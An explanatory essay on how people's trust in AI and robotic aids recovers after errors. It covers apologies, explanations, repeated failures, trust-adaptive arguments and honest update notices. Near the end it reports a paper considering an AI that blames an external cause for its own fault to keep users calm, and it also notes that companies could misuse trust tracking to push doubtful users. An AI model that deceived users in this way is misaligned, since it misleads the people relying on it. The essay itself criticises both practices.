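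An apology may restore some parts of trust more than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot that had failed showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The 30 participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost when the robot failed to deliver materials, and 38% when it failed to gather information. Most of the recovery came from ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which was appropriate because an apology is not evidence of competence. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the same failures without the apology, so some trust might have returned anyway.

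### Errors and deliberate choices

Some bad advice comes from an aid that is working as intended. A designer might set a screening aid to raise fewer false alarms, knowing that it will miss more tumours. Apologising for a malfunction when it misses one would be misleading.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a simulated military mission. A human or robotic partner led the way and warned participants of danger. After participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and its integrity (whether it followed acceptable principles).

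Explaining the error restored all three ratings, while explaining the choice restored only the rating of ability. This makes sense, because people who learn that the partner knowingly accepted the danger have no reason to think it will protect them next time. An explanation can reveal a disagreement about goals that better performance will not resolve.

Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and robotic partners, whereas in the experiments with estimates, people reduced their reliance on the AI more than on a person. Those experiments measured how far people moved towards advice, while Kox and colleagues measured opinions of the partner. The tasks also differed, so the results do not settle whether an explanation works better when it comes from a person than from a machine.

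### Repeated errors

A second error can undo trust that was repaired after the first. One participant in Pareek and colleagues' study trusted the AI again after it apologized, then lost that trust when it misidentified a cow.

The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment in which Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises with 240 people. None of the four fully repaired trust after a robot had made three mistakes. The researchers were concerned that people would miss out on the benefits of robots that could learn from their mistakes, but people have good reason to stop believing a robot's promises if it keeps failing.

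Bayes' rule shows how quickly new errors can undo the effect of an update notice. Suppose an aid is right 50% of the time, and a user who reads the notice believes there is an 80% chance that an update has raised this to 90%. A working update would make errors five times less likely, so each new error is strong evidence that the update failed.

| | Probability that the update worked | Accuracy the user should expect |
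|---|---|---|
| After the notice | 80% | 82% |
| After one more error | 44% | 68% |
| After a second error in a row | 14% | 56% |

The user should not give up after the first error, since even an aid that is right 90% of the time will sometimes be wrong. Three correct answers after that error would bring the probability that the update worked back above 80%. But if the developer responds to a second error by repeating the same notice, the user has little reason to believe it as readily as the first time.

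### Helping with the next decision

A designer can help users judge the next recommendation whatever their level of trust, instead of trying to restore trust. *Adjust for Trust* tested this in 2025. In each experiment, people worked through 30 science questions or medical cases. For each one, they answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

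When doctors' trust in the AI was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The AI was right about 71% of the time and doctors working alone about 74%, so it didn't make sense to always accept or always reject the AI's diagnoses.

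The researchers therefore added a short argument for the AI's answer when a person's last trust rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written both kinds of text in advance. The table gives the range of results for doctors making diagnoses and for members of the public answering science questions, compared with people who saw neither kind of text.

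| Trust before the decision | Added text | Effect on reliance | Improvement in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Argument for the AI's answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons the answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | 8–20% |

These improvements apply only to decisions made when trust was very low or very high and the person had first disagreed with the AI. Showing arguments all the time worked less well, and arguments for every answer made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Perhaps people stopped reading the arguments closely, or saw so many misleading ones that they no longer believed the good ones.

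A forced ten-second pause, which gave users time to think, also improved decisions when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not improve accuracy.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. When people with very low or very high trust in the model answered science questions, their final accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. People with low trust rejected 44% of the model's right answers, down from 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong ones, down from 56%. Each group had only 30 people, and many still made the wrong choice.

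The method depended on a trust rating after every decision, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour. It also treated any rating above 8 as too high, though such a rating may be right for a very accurate aid. A better trigger would be the gap between the user's trust and the aid's accuracy on that kind of case. A company that mainly wanted people to use its aid more could also misuse the method by pressing doubtful users harder and never warning trusting ones. The researchers oppose using the method for manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

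### When the message improves and the aid does not

A persuasive message does harm if it restores reliance on an aid that has not improved. Suppose a user working alone is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. When she and the aid disagree, she switches to its answer 20% of the time before an update notice and 80% of the time afterwards.

| | User's final accuracy before she believes the notice | User's final accuracy after she believes it |
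|---|---|---|
| Aid is still right 60% of the time | 68% | 62% |
| Aid is now right 90% of the time | 74% | 86% |

The same notice raises her accuracy by 12 percentage points if the update worked and lowers it by 6 if nothing changed. Her trust rating would rise in both cases, so a company could not use trust ratings to tell a useful notice from a harmful one.

In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the aid's accuracy returned to 80% for everyone, so the results don't show how an update notice affects people whose aid has not improved. To test whether the notice misleads them, researchers would have to show it both to people whose aid stays at 20% accuracy and to people whose aid recovers, then compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. Users who get no feedback are most at risk of being misled, since they may not notice that the errors have continued.

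False explanations create a similar problem. OwnYourAI reports that the 2026 apology paper considers whether an AI system might sometimes blame an external cause for an internal fault, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm in a dangerous situation. Calm may be valuable for a few minutes, but a driver who blames a temporary loss of signal will follow the aid again once the signal returns, even if the real fault is in its maps.

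An honest update notice would give users enough information to decide how much the aid's past results still apply. For the aid that identified 98 of 100 daytime photos of animals but only 10 of 20 taken at night, "We have improved our model" would encourage users to trust it more on every photo. A more useful notice might be: "The previous version often misidentified animals at night. We have retrained it on more night photos. On 200 new night photos, it identified 164, compared with 98 for the old version. Its results on daytime photos have not changed."

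With this notice, a user should raise their trust in the aid on night photos to about 82%, still well below the level for daytime photos. The test must use photos the developer did not train the aid on, or it will exaggerate the improvement. It must also include tasks the aid already did well, because retraining can make some of them worse. If the developer has not yet tested the change, the notice should make that clear so that users know to keep checking.

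An apology can be honest if it comes from someone who can regret the error and act on it. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots were responsible for what they did, 31% of participants pointed to the people who build, control or use them. A developer who writes "we released this version without testing it on night photos, and we are sorry" accepts responsibility and gives users a reason to check the aid's earlier answers. Users may still be relying on those answers, and fixing the model does not correct them.
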